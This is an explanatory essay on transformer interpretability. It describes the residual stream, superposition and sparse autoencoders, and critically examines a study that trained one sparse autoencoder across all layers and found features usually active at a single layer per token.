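# Features Active at One Layer or at Many in a Transformer's Residual Stream

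## The residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before computing a probability for every possible next token. The model keeps one vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, depends on what this vector holds at each layer and whether something present at one layer is still there at the next.

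Researchers usually examine the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that splits it into a few parts, each of which ideally stands for something recognisable. When a group at the University of Bristol trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a model, each part tended to be active at only one layer for any given token. This surprised the group, but it is surprising only under the standard account of how a transformer stores information.

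### A running sum

A layer here means one transformer block. It has an attention part, which brings in material from other tokens, and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Write x(n) for a token's vector just after block n, and x(0) for its embedding, the vector it starts with. The update rule is

x(n+1) = x(n) + attention(n+1) + MLP(n+1)

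where the last two terms are the vectors that the two parts of block n+1 put out. The plus signs matter most. A block does not replace the vector it receives, it adds to it. Apply the rule again and again, down to the embedding, and you get

x(n) = x(0) + attention(1) + MLP(1) + attention(2) + MLP(2) + … + attention(n) + MLP(n)

This view of the model goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* described the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. In the field's jargon, layers "read" from the stream and "write" to it, so each term in the sum is a write.

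In a toy stream of two numbers, if block 3 writes (2, 0), that vector is still one of the terms in the stream's sum after block 20. The blocks in between may add (0, 5) and (0, −1), which leave the first number at 2. To remove the 2, a later block has to write −2 to the first number. People often compare the stream to a memory because what a block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it.

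Deletion probably happens. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of it in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so that they subtract whatever they detect. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) follows the output of one early attention head in a small model, GELU-4L, and proposes a way to measure how much of such an output is erased by later components. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a cruder check, the cosine similarity between a layer's write and the resulting stream (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite). It treats a value near zero as a new feature, a negative value as erasure and a positive value as amplification. This is a reasonable guide to a layer's overall effect, but a layer that erases one thing and amplifies another could also score near zero.

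A write can also fade without being cancelled. The stream's vector tends to get longer with depth, and each part of a block rescales it to a standard size before reading it, a step known as layer normalisation. Since every write enters the sum with the same weight, the share of any one layer shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes. A write of length 2 is a fifth as long as a stream of length 10 and a twentieth as long as a stream of length 40. Later layers also receive only the total, so block 30 can use what block 3 wrote only if that write has survived every addition in between. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) makes this point in arguing for a different design.

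Attention Residuals, a scheme from the team behind the Kimi models, already makes each layer's input a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which the weights add up to one and each layer has its own learned vector for setting them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses a less resource-intensive version, which sums the outputs of transformer blocks in groups of four. In a model like this, an early write could have a large weight at one layer and almost none at the next without any layer deleting it. Most published work with sparse autoencoders, though, has used models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2, which keep the plain sum.

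### Between layers and between tokens

We can picture the residual stream as a grid, with tokens along the bottom and layers up the side. Each cell holds one vector, and each token's running sum goes straight up its column.

Attention connects the columns. An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can attend to, combines information from those tokens' vectors according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's column. The head copies information rather than moving it, since the source columns keep everything they had. The MLP has no access to other columns.

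In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the embedding of "gave" contains nothing about Mary. If the vector above "gave" holds information about her at layer 10, attention must have brought it from another token's column. So a feature that first appears in one column at layer 10 may have been present in another column since layer 2. Whether a feature persists is a question about a single column, and evidence about the text as a whole should not be used to answer it.

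### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents: that the text is in French, say, or that a word is someone's first name. The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible vectors, and that the vector is roughly a sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength:

x ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

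You can read off one feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results). In the best-known example of meaningful directions, from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". In the residual stream, researchers have to find the directions, because there is no reason to expect them to line up with the individual numbers in the list. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that behaves identically.

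How far the assumption holds is an open question. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list a fair number of counterexamples. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also mentions features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

A space with 512 dimensions has only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably needs to represent far more than 512 features. Superposition is the idea that the model represents them using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

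Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

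This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present with strength 1, the dot product for each of its neighbours is about 0.31, as though they were slightly present too. The network can filter out these small false readings provided that features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

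Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The main evidence is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Still, many neurons share the stream's limited space. Each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have been able to write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

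Superposition also complicates the picture of the running sum. If block 3 writes a feature and block 8 writes a neighbouring one, the first feature's dot product changes by about a third of the new write, even though its original term is still in the sum, unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. Its encoder turns a vector x into a list z of activations, one for each of its latents, the units of its hidden layer. Nearly all of these activations are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the few that are left. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two steps are

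z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction for one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂ over many vectors. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k and instead penalized the total activation, which had the side effect of pushing every activation towards zero, a problem TopK avoids.

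Here is a small example with a three-dimensional stream, four latents, k = 2 and b = 0. The vector to rebuild is x = (2, 2.2, 2.1). For simplicity, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each latent's direction, though a trained encoder need not do exactly this.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
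| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.34 | 0 |

The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) to get (2, 1.8, 2.4), which is close to x. The error is (0, 0.4, −0.3), with a squared length of 0.25. It is the half unit along latent 3 that TopK discarded. Real SAEs work the same way with many more latents. They typically keep 32 out of tens of thousands, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

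Whether 0.25 is a large error depends on how much the vectors vary to begin with. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) takes care of this:

FVU = (squared distance between x and x̂) ÷ (variance of x)

The variance is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean, so an SAE that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. If the variance in the toy case were 12.5 and the SAE reconstructed every vector as well as this one, the FVU would be 0.02. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (the Bristol paper), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) chose the FVU over the plain squared error because vectors from different layers can differ a lot in length. The plain error would have made the autoencoder concentrate on the layers with the longest vectors.

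A low FVU does not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited latents. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by using a separate latent for each, but nobody would learn anything from those latents.

A latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature. Barez and colleagues describe several ways in which latents can fail to correspond to features. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction, which is called absorption. And when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match, so conclusions drawn from a single latent in a single SAE may be unreliable.

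### What it means for a feature to stay

Suppose a feature appears in a token's vector at layer 5. "Is it still there at layer 6?" could mean at least three things, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

Information persists to layer 6 if one can still recover it from the vector there by some means. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors from that layer. The probe for layer 6 may use completely different directions from the probe for layer 5.

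A feature's direction persists if the dot product with that direction still detects the feature at later layers. The information can survive even if the direction does not. In the toy stream, a block could write −2 along (1, 0, 0) and +2 along a previously unused direction. The dot product with the old direction would then be zero, but a new probe would easily find the feature.

Whether the same latent stays active depends on the SAE as well as on the model. In the table's example, if the next block writes two units along latent 3, it adds (0, 1.6, −1.2) and the residual stream becomes (2, 3.8, 0.9). The encoder output for latent 1 is still 2.0, but latent 3 has risen from 0.5 to 2.5 and latent 2 is still at 3.0, so with k = 2 latent 1 drops to zero. Anyone who looked only at the active latents would conclude that the feature had gone, even though the model has not changed it.

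A latent that stops activating is weak evidence that a direction has changed, and weaker evidence that information is lost. A latent that stays active is stronger evidence that the direction and the information persist, but it is not conclusive. When directions overlap, the latent could stay active because a neighbouring feature now activates it.

Lawson and colleagues started from the simplest case, in which a block writes a feature, the residual sum carries it to later layers, and its direction doesn't change. The corresponding latent should then "switch on" at that block's layer and remain active at later ones. This expectation is natural given the update rule, and it is why they trained a single SAE on all layers, since a latent can only stay active across layers if the same latent exists at each of them.

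Lawson and colleagues also expected to find many latents active at several layers because the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports cosine similarities between neighbouring layers that are often close to 1, and attributes them to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the shared 10 they are at right angles. Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average vector at each layer before comparing neighbours, which should remove much of this effect, and the vectors were still fairly similar, more so in larger models.

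## The experiment with one autoencoder for every layer

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on a single layer. If you train one on layer 5 and another on layer 6, latent 812 in the first has no particular relation to latent 812 in the second. You could try to pair latents by comparing their directions or the text that activates them, but then your measurement of whether a latent stays active from one layer to the next would depend on how well you paired them. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by training one SAE on vectors from every layer of the model. They call it a multi-layer SAE, although the SAE itself has one hidden layer like any other.

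### How the layers go in

There are two ways to train one SAE on several layers. In a model with six layers and 512 dimensions, you could join a token's six vectors end to end into one vector of 3,072 numbers, or present them separately as six training examples of 512 numbers each.

Lawson and colleagues started with the first option but abandoned it. A joined vector has a single set of latent activations for all six layers (as in a crosscoder), so it can't show whether a latent is active at one layer and inactive at another, which is what they wanted to study. They also doubted that one set of latents could sensibly describe everything a token's vector holds across the layers. In early layers, the vector probably holds mostly the token itself and its position, and in later layers, after attention has added information from other tokens, more complex properties of the surrounding text.

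The multi-layer SAE treats the vector from each layer as a separate example. The input doesn't include which layer a vector came from, and each latent has the same direction at every layer. Sharing one direction is a strong assumption, because the SAE can register a feature as persistent only if the feature's direction stays roughly the same across layers.

They used five Pythia models (70m, 160m, 410m, 1b and 1.4b, named by parameter count), GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. These models have between 6 and 28 layers. For each model, they took the vectors just after every block, leaving out the embedding, and standardised them to zero mean and unit variance. They used 1 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, which gave 6 billion training vectors for Pythia-70m and 24 billion for Pythia-1.4b. Gemma's SAE improved more slowly than the others, so they kept training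 it to about 2.5 billion tokens.

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions. Its default was 64, which gives 32,768 latents for Pythia-70m. The sparsity k was 32, so only the 32 largest latents count as active for any one vector. Each token therefore has 192 latent activations across the six layers. These could come from as few as 32 distinct latents, each active at every layer, or as many as 192, each active at only one. The standard account of the residual stream suggests a number closer to 32.

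### Reconstruction compared with single-layer SAEs

These results are useful only if the multi-layer SAE describes the vectors well. To check this, Lawson and colleagues trained ordinary single-layer SAEs on Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m with the same settings and tested each one on every layer. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for Pythia-70m, where lower is better. It stops at layer 5 because they left out the last layer, whose vectors are used only to predict the next token and so probably have a different structure.

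| Layer of the test vectors | SAE trained on that layer | Multi-layer SAE | SAE trained on the layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.069 | – |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.474 |

The multi-layer SAE is slightly worse than the specialist at every layer, but never by more than 0.02. It manages this with no more latents than each specialist has, which suggests that the layers share many of them. (It could also mean that the specialists had latents to spare.)

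More surprisingly, the last column shows that an SAE trained one layer too early leaves about four times as much variance unexplained as one trained on the correct layer. Larger gaps increase the error further. The layer 5 SAE has an FVU of 0.865 on layer 1, hardly better than guessing the average vector every time. Directions that change between layers would produce this, but so would new features that the earlier dictionary has no latents for, or a shift in the average vector. In Pythia-410m, there is a sharp break between the SAEs for layers 5 and 6 rather than a gradual change.

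A second check is to put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions get, usually by the rise in cross-entropy loss. A rise of 0.4 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about two thirds of what it was. In Pythia-70m, the multi-layer SAE raised the loss less than the single-layer SAEs did at the first two layers, by the same amount at the fourth, and by more at the third and fifth.

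Across the Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE's FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11 and the rise in loss was between 0.40 and 0.57. GPT-2 small had a similar FVU but a rise of 0.76. Llama had an FVU of 0.30 but a rise of only 0.35. Gemma had the largest rise in loss, 1.48, even after the extra training. A rise that large cuts the correct token's probability to less than a quarter of its original value. Results on Gemma deserve less weight than those on Pythia because Gemma's SAE leaves out more of what the model uses.

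### Ten million tokens and one prompt

Lawson and colleagues first looked at heatmaps in which each column is a latent, each row is a layer, and the colour shows the share of the latent's total activation at that layer. They sorted the latents by their average layer.

The heatmap for 10 million tokens of test text showed most latents active at several layers, as the researchers had expected. In the same heatmap for the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a much greater proportion of latents were active at only one layer. Results were similar for GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama, except that in Llama an unusually large share of latents were active only at the first layer, even over the 10 million tokens.

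Some of this contrast would appear whatever the model did, because a latent has ten million chances to turn up at a new layer in the first heatmap and only about ten in the second. It is better to compare the second heatmap with what we would expect if features persisted across layers. If a feature appeared at layer 3 and stayed, a single token would be enough to fill several rows of that latent's column, but for most latents those rows were empty.

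The prompt's heatmap also pools all the tokens in the prompt. If a latent is active at layer 2 on "Mary" and at layer 5 on "store", its column shows two layers even though it was active at only one on each token. Pooling makes activity look more spread out across layers than it is on any one token, but the heatmap still showed latents active over a narrow range of layers.

How the heatmaps are scaled doesn't seem to matter much. Scaling every latent to the same total hides that some are far more active than others, but the unscaled versions look similar. A bigger limitation is that the finding is judged by eye from the heatmaps. Lawson and colleagues didn't report the percentage of cases in which a latent was active at exactly one layer for one token, which would have measured it most directly. The main prompt is also a single short sentence, though the first version of their paper had heatmaps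 for other prompts.

### The two variance ratios

To put numbers on the heatmaps, Lawson and colleagues treated the layer as a random variable. Write h(j, t, ℓ) for the activation of latent j on token t at layer ℓ. Then define

P(L = ℓ | J = j, T = t) = h(j, t, ℓ) ÷ (sum of h(j, t, ℓ′) over all layers ℓ′)

For a token on which a latent is active, the share of the latent's activation at each layer gives a distribution over layers. If all of the activation is at layer 3, the variance of this distribution is zero. If half is at layer 3 and half at layer 4, the variance is 0.25.

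They used this variance at three levels:

- Var(L | J, T) is the variance for one latent on one token.
- Var(L | J) is the variance for one latent over all the tokens on which it is active.
- Var(L) is the variance over all latents and tokens.

Every latent counts equally, however rare it is. Variances grow with the number of layers, so to compare models they took ratios:

many-token ratio = E[Var(L | J)] ÷ Var(L)

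one-token ratio = E[Var(L | J, T)] ÷ E[Var(L | J)]

where E is an average over latents, and over tokens too where T appears. The many-token ratio is high if each latent roams over much of the model's depth, and low if each has its own layer and stays there. The one-token ratio is high if a latent covers as many layers on a single token as it does over the whole text.

Here is an invented example with six layers and three latents. Whenever a latent is active, its activation is 1.

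| Latent | Layers at which it is active | Variance on one token | Variance over all tokens | One-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 3 and 5, on four different tokens | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 to 5 on every token | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| C | 1 and 2 on one token, 4 and 5 on another | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Latent B behaves as the standard account of the residual stream predicts. It switches on at layer 2 and stays on for a while, and it does this on every token, so its variance on a single token equals its total variance. Latent A is active at only one layer on any given token. Its average layer is 3 and its squared distances from that average are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so its variance is 2, all of which comes from differences between tokens. Latent C is active at two neighbouring layers on each token, which gives a variance of 0.25 on a single token. Over both tokens its layers are 1, 2, 4 and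 5, which gives a variance of 2.5.

If these three were the whole dictionary, the one-token ratio would be the average of the one-token variances (0.5) divided by the average of the many-token variances (1.92), or 0.26. This is lower than the average of the three ratios (0.37) because latents with larger many-token variances have more influence on the result. The many-token ratio would be 97%, since all three have nearly the same average layer.

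In the real models, the many-token ratio was between 54 and 88%, and the one-token ratio was roughly 1 to 10%. The variance over all tokens is the sum of the average variance on single tokens and the variance of a latent's average layer from one token to another. The first part is about 1 to 10% of the total, so the other 90 to 99% comes from latents being active around different layers on different tokens. A typical latent therefore resembles A or C much more than B.

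The abstract says that the variance over many tokens is "about two orders of magnitude greater" than on a single token. This fits only the low end of the range, since a ratio of 1% means a hundredfold difference but a ratio of 10% means only a tenfold one.

### What the one-token ratio means in layers

A short calculation, which is not in the paper by Lawson and colleagues, suggests that a one-token ratio of a few per cent is not enough by itself to show that a latent is active at one layer at a time.

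If a latent is equally active at w successive layers, the variance of its layer is

(w² − 1) ÷ 12

The formula (w² − 1) ÷ 12 gives 0 for one layer, 0.25 for two and 1.25 for four, matching latents A, C and B in the table. In a 24-layer model, a latent whose activity over many tokens is spread evenly over all the layers has a variance of (576 − 1) ÷ 12, or about 47.9. One per cent of that is 0.479, which corresponds to w ≈ 2.6. Ten per cent is 4.79, which corresponds to w ≈ 7.6.

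So we would see ratios of 1% and 10% if latents stayed active for about 2.6 and 7.6 consecutive layers, respectively. Since 7.6 layers is nearly a third of the model, I doubt many people would describe a latent active for that long as being active at a single layer.

Assuming an even spread over all 24 layers favors longer runs. With half the variance, the runs shrink to about 2 and 5.5 layers, which is still more than one. But the formula also assumes equal activation throughout the run. A latent with 90% of its activation at one layer and 10% at the next has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an equal split, so weak activation at an extra layer adds little to the ratio. The real runs could therefore be longer than the formula suggests.

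The ratio is also an average, so very different patterns can produce the same value. In the 24-layer case, suppose that latents are active at exactly one layer nine times out of ten and at all 24 layers the tenth time. The average variance on one token is then a tenth of 47.9, so the ratio is again 10%. "Usually active at a single layer" would be a fair description of these latents, but it would be false for the 7.6-layer runs. Distinguishing the two patterns requires something like the heatmaps.

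Two models with different numbers of layers could also have the same ratio while their latents stay on for very different numbers of layers. In six-layer Pythia-70m, an evenly spread latent has a variance of 2.9, so a ratio of 10% corresponds to runs of about 2.1 layers rather than 7.6.

The ratio shows that a latent covers far less of the model's depth on one token than over the whole text. The claim that a latent is usually active at just one layer on a given token is based on the heatmaps.

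### Entropy and layer counts

Variance depends on the distance between the layers where a latent is active, so a latent active at layers 1 and 6 has a larger variance than one active at layers 3, 4 and 5, even though it is active at fewer layers. Lawson and colleagues accepted this because they expected latents to be active at consecutive layers, and the heatmaps mostly looked that way. They also tried two measures that ignore the distance between layers.

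One measure is the entropy of a latent's distribution over layers, divided by the largest possible entropy. It is 0 if the latent is active at only one layer and 1 if it is equally active at all of them. In the six-layer example, latent A scores 0.58, and B and C both score 0.77 because each divides its activity equally among four layers. The variance over all tokens was twice as large for C as for B.

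The other is the fraction of the model's layers at which a latent is active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens.

These measures give conflicting results as the number of latents in the dictionary grows. The many-token ratio rises, while the entropy and the layer count fall. The three trends would be consistent if latents in larger dictionaries were active at fewer layers that were further apart, but nobody seems to have checked this. In the first version, Lawson and colleagues used the standard deviation of the layer on Pythia-70m and found no steady trend. The standard deviation changed by less than half while the number of latents grew more than a hundredfold.

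Measured by variance or entropy, latents spread over more layers in larger Pythia models, although the rise in entropy is slight. According to the appendix's text, the layer count falls with model size, but a figure caption there reports no clear trend.

I would not put much weight on the layer count. With 32 places per vector and 32,768 latents, the average latent in Pythia-70m is active on about 9,800 of the 10 million tokens at each layer, just under the threshold. Pythia-1.4b has four times as many latents sharing the same 32 places, so its average latent is active on only about 2,400. A larger dictionary or a wider model therefore pushes latents below the threshold however they are spread over layers. Lawson and colleagues say that the count depends strongly on the threshold and that their variance ratios do not have this problem.

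None of this directly shows what happens on a single token, because both alternative measures were calculated over all 10 million tokens. Only the heatmaps and the one-token ratio support the single-token result.

### Similar vectors, different latents

Single-layer activity is surprising partly because vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. Lawson and colleagues measured this similarity in six Pythia models, including the 2.8b model, for which they trained no multi-layer SAE. The similarity increased with model size, as they had predicted, reasoning that each block of a larger model should make a smaller change.

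A simple example shows how much the active latents can change between similar vectors. Suppose a vector is the sum of 32 features, each with strength 1 and all at right angles. The next block adds eight more features of the same strength, at right angles to the rest, and leaves the original 32 alone. The new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one. If the SAE has a latent for each feature and keeps 32 of the 40, at least 24 of the original latents stay active. In this simple example, a latent active at one layer has at least a three in four chance of being active at the next.

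Real features aren't equally strong or at right angles, and the similarity in the smaller Pythia models may well be lower than 0.89. Still, the heatmaps show much more turnover than this estimate. Either the vectors change in ways that affect the SAE's latents more than the cosine similarity, or the SAE encodes nearly the same vector with different latents.

In the first version, when they had trained multi-layer SAEs only on Pythia-70m and 160m, Lawson and colleagues speculated that smaller changes from block to block would allow more latents to be active at several layers. With more models, they found that the many-token ratio broadly rises with size, which they describe as consistent with the rise in similarity. The two results are consistent but only loosely related, because similarity compares one token's vector at two neighbouring layers, and the many-token ratio can be high without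 any latent being active at two neighbouring layers on the same token, as with latent A. The one-token ratio would be the natural measure to compare with similarity, but it depends on depth, which makes the comparison hard to interpret across models.

### Checking for duplicate latents

The SAE could split a persistent feature into several latents, each active at only one layer. For example, it could learn one latent for "French text at layer 3" and another for "French text at layer 4", with slightly different directions, even though the feature would be present throughout.

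Duplicates of this kind should have similar directions. Lawson and colleagues therefore calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of latent directions in the dictionary and compared the results with those for two artificial dictionaries. The first contained only random directions, so it had no duplicates. To make the second, they generated a smaller set of random vectors, copied each vector once per layer, and added noise to every copy. The noise was as large as the original vector, so two copies of the same vector had a similarity of about 0.5.

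The histogram for the second dictionary has a bump at 0.5. The bump is tiny and visible only on a logarithmic scale, because even a dictionary made entirely of sixfold copies has few duplicate pairs. With Pythia-70m's 32,768 latents, about 82,000 of the 537 million pairs would be duplicates, or 0.015%. The real dictionaries had slightly more high similarities than random directions, but few large ones compared with this bump.

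The paper measures how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour, the most similar other latent in the dictionary. This measure is easier to interpret because it has one value per latent. The average similarity was 0.275 in Pythia-70m and fell with model size to 0.180 in Pythia-1.4b. A rough calculation from the normal distribution gives about 0.18 for random directions in Pythia-70m. So the typical latent's nearest neighbour is somewhat closer than chance would predict, but far from a copy.

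This is good evidence against wholesale duplication with small changes in direction, but much weaker evidence against duplication with large ones. If the direction for French text turned so far between layers 3 and 6 that the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.2, the SAE would need separate latents for them, and this check would be unlikely to reveal the duplication. The check also compares only directions, so finding out whether the few close pairs are layer-by-layer versions of one feature would require testing whether they are active on the same tokens at different layers.

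### The tuned lens

The multi-layer SAE assumes that a feature has the same direction at every layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to relax this assumption by bringing the vectors from all layers closer to a common set of directions before passing them to the SAE. They did this with the tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues developed in 2023 for a different purpose.

The original purpose was to find out what a model would predict if it stopped early. A simple way to do this, the logit lens, is to take a vector from a middle layer and apply the final step that normally turns the last layer's vector into next-token scores. This works poorly if middle layers use different directions from the last one. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction,

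x′ = x + Wx + b

with a separate matrix W and offset b for each layer. Training adjusts W and b so that the prediction from x′ comes as close as possible to the model's actual prediction.

Lawson and colleagues applied these corrections to every vector, trained a multi-layer SAE on the corrected vectors, and reversed the corrections on the decoder's output. They used Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, with lenses that Belrose's team had already trained. If features persist across layers and only their directions change, and the lenses undo that change, latents should stay active over more layers.

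The lens had mixed results. On a single prompt, the heatmaps showed a modest increase in activity at several layers, and the one-token ratio rose. But the many-token ratio fell from at least 54% without the lens to between 37 and 41% with it, and the layer count also fell.

The one-token ratio may have risen partly because its denominator, the variance over many tokens, fell. If that variance drops from 60 to 40% of the total and the total stays the same, the ratio rises by half without any latent staying on longer. The heatmaps suggest a small real increase.

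The lens made the vectors easier to reconstruct. The FVU fell from 0.097 to 0.030 in Pythia-70m and by smaller amounts in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. But the effect on the models' predictions was inconsistent. The rise in loss from using reconstructed vectors halved in Pythia-70m and doubled in Pythia-410m. In Pythia-160m it became slightly negative, meaning the model predicted text slightly better from the reconstructed vectors than from its own.

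A less prominent result suggests that the lens does not give the layers a common set of directions. If it did, an SAE trained on one layer should work better on other layers when the lens is applied to both. In Pythia-70m it worked slightly worse. The FVU of the layer 1 SAE on layer 2 was 0.380 without the lens and 0.402 with it. The damage to predictions often grew much more. For example, using the layer 5 SAE on layer 1 raised the loss by 3.7 without the lens and by 8.7 with it.

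This isn't very surprising, because training rewards the lens only for matching the final prediction. Suppose that layers 5 to 10 use a feature for "inside a quotation", that its direction changes between layers 5 and 6, and that it doesn't affect the prediction made from either layer. Matching the final prediction then doesn't require the lens to line up the two directions. Training also includes a penalty that pulls W towards zero, so the lens will tend to leave such features unchanged. Later layers use these features, so one might expect the residual stream to carry them forward.

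The lens could also align different features. "Mary is the person receiving something" at layer 5 and "the next word is Mary" at layer 10 both make "Mary" a likely next token, so the lens may translate them into similar directions. If a single latent then stayed active from layer 5 to layer 10, that would show only that both layers support the same prediction.

In their conclusion, Lawson and colleagues nevertheless name "representation drift", perhaps together with larger changes to the stream in later layers, as a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs. Changing directions may well be the explanation, but the tuned lens experiment gives it little support, because the latents did not stay active across many more layers with the lens. Drift remains plausible mainly because the lens may have failed to undo it.

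A more direct test would fit the map from one layer to the next. *ReSAE* (2026) has a suitable method, though it uses it for something else. For two selected layers, it fits a matrix A and an offset c so that

later vector ≈ A × (earlier vector) + c

and then trains the later layer's SAE only on what this prediction misses. The aim is for each SAE to describe what is new at its layer. One could instead use A to translate a latent's direction from the earlier layer and look for it at the later one. Since the fit covers the whole vector, it would include features with no effect on the final prediction.

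Even this map would need careful interpretation. If the feature "inside a quotation" at layer 5 usually comes before the feature "a speaker's name is due" at layer 6, the map will predict the second from the first, whether or not the model carried any information forward between those layers.

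## The view that features are carried forward unchanged

The simplest account of persistence is that a feature keeps the same direction from the block that writes it to the layers that use it. The heatmaps from the multi-layer SAE seem to be evidence against this account, but there are good reasons to believe it that are independent of multi-layer SAEs.

### Why a later layer needs the same direction

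Elhage and colleagues supported their description of the residual stream as a communication channel with some simple algebra. Suppose a neuron in block 3 writes along a direction o, and a neuron in block 10 has input weights r, so that it responds to the dot product of r with the stream. Because the stream is a sum, the part of this response that comes from the earlier neuron is

(strength of the write) × (r · o)

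apart from the rescaling done by layer normalisation. Blocks 4 to 9 do not appear in the formula. It is as if a wire ran directly from one neuron to the other, and Elhage and colleagues call the strength of this wire a virtual weight. For two whole layers, the virtual weights are the product of the first layer's output matrix and the second layer's input matrix.

After training, r and o are the same for every prompt. The wire therefore works only if what block 3 writes still points in the same direction when it reaches block 10. If a block in between turned the feature to a new direction on half of all prompts, the neuron in block 10 would not detect it on those prompts. Leaving the direction alone also requires no computation, whereas changing it requires some block to cancel the old direction and write the new one.

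Attention makes more components depend on what a block writes to the residual stream. A head in block 10 processing one token may depend on what block 3 wrote at an earlier token's position, and the head uses the same fixed input weights for every token.

The residual stream also seems to have room for many such messages. Each attention head writes to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other. In the models that Elhage and colleagues examined, the token embeddings and the final prediction step mostly used a small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free for layers to communicate.

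However, this argument rests on the transformer's design, and the models in their paper had at most two layers and no MLPs. A two-layer model has no layer between the one that writes a feature and the one that reads it, so no feature has to persist through an intermediate layer. *Talking Heads* offers evidence from a deeper model, GPT-2. It traces a mechanism for suppressing some items in a prompt and finds that earlier layers represent features in very low-dimensional subspaces (three dimensions in one case), from which later layers retrieve them.

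The argument also sets only a minimum on how long a feature lasts. If block 3 writes a feature and block 5 is the last to use it, the feature has to be present at layers 3 and 4. After that it stays by default, but a later block could overwrite it without disrupting the computation. Even if block 10 needs the same information, it could read a copy that block 6 made in another direction, so the original need not last beyond layer 5.

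### One dictionary for twelve layers of BERT

Three years before the Bristol paper, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, trained a single dictionary on all 12 layers of BERT, which has a 768-dimensional stream. They reasoned that if each layer's vector contains everything that earlier layers added, the same dictionary should work for all of them. Like an SAE, their method rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions, but instead of an encoder it uses an optimisation to find each vector's coefficients, balancing the size of the error against the total of the coefficients. Features at layers 2 and 8 count as the same feature if they use the same learned direction, even if different text activates them.

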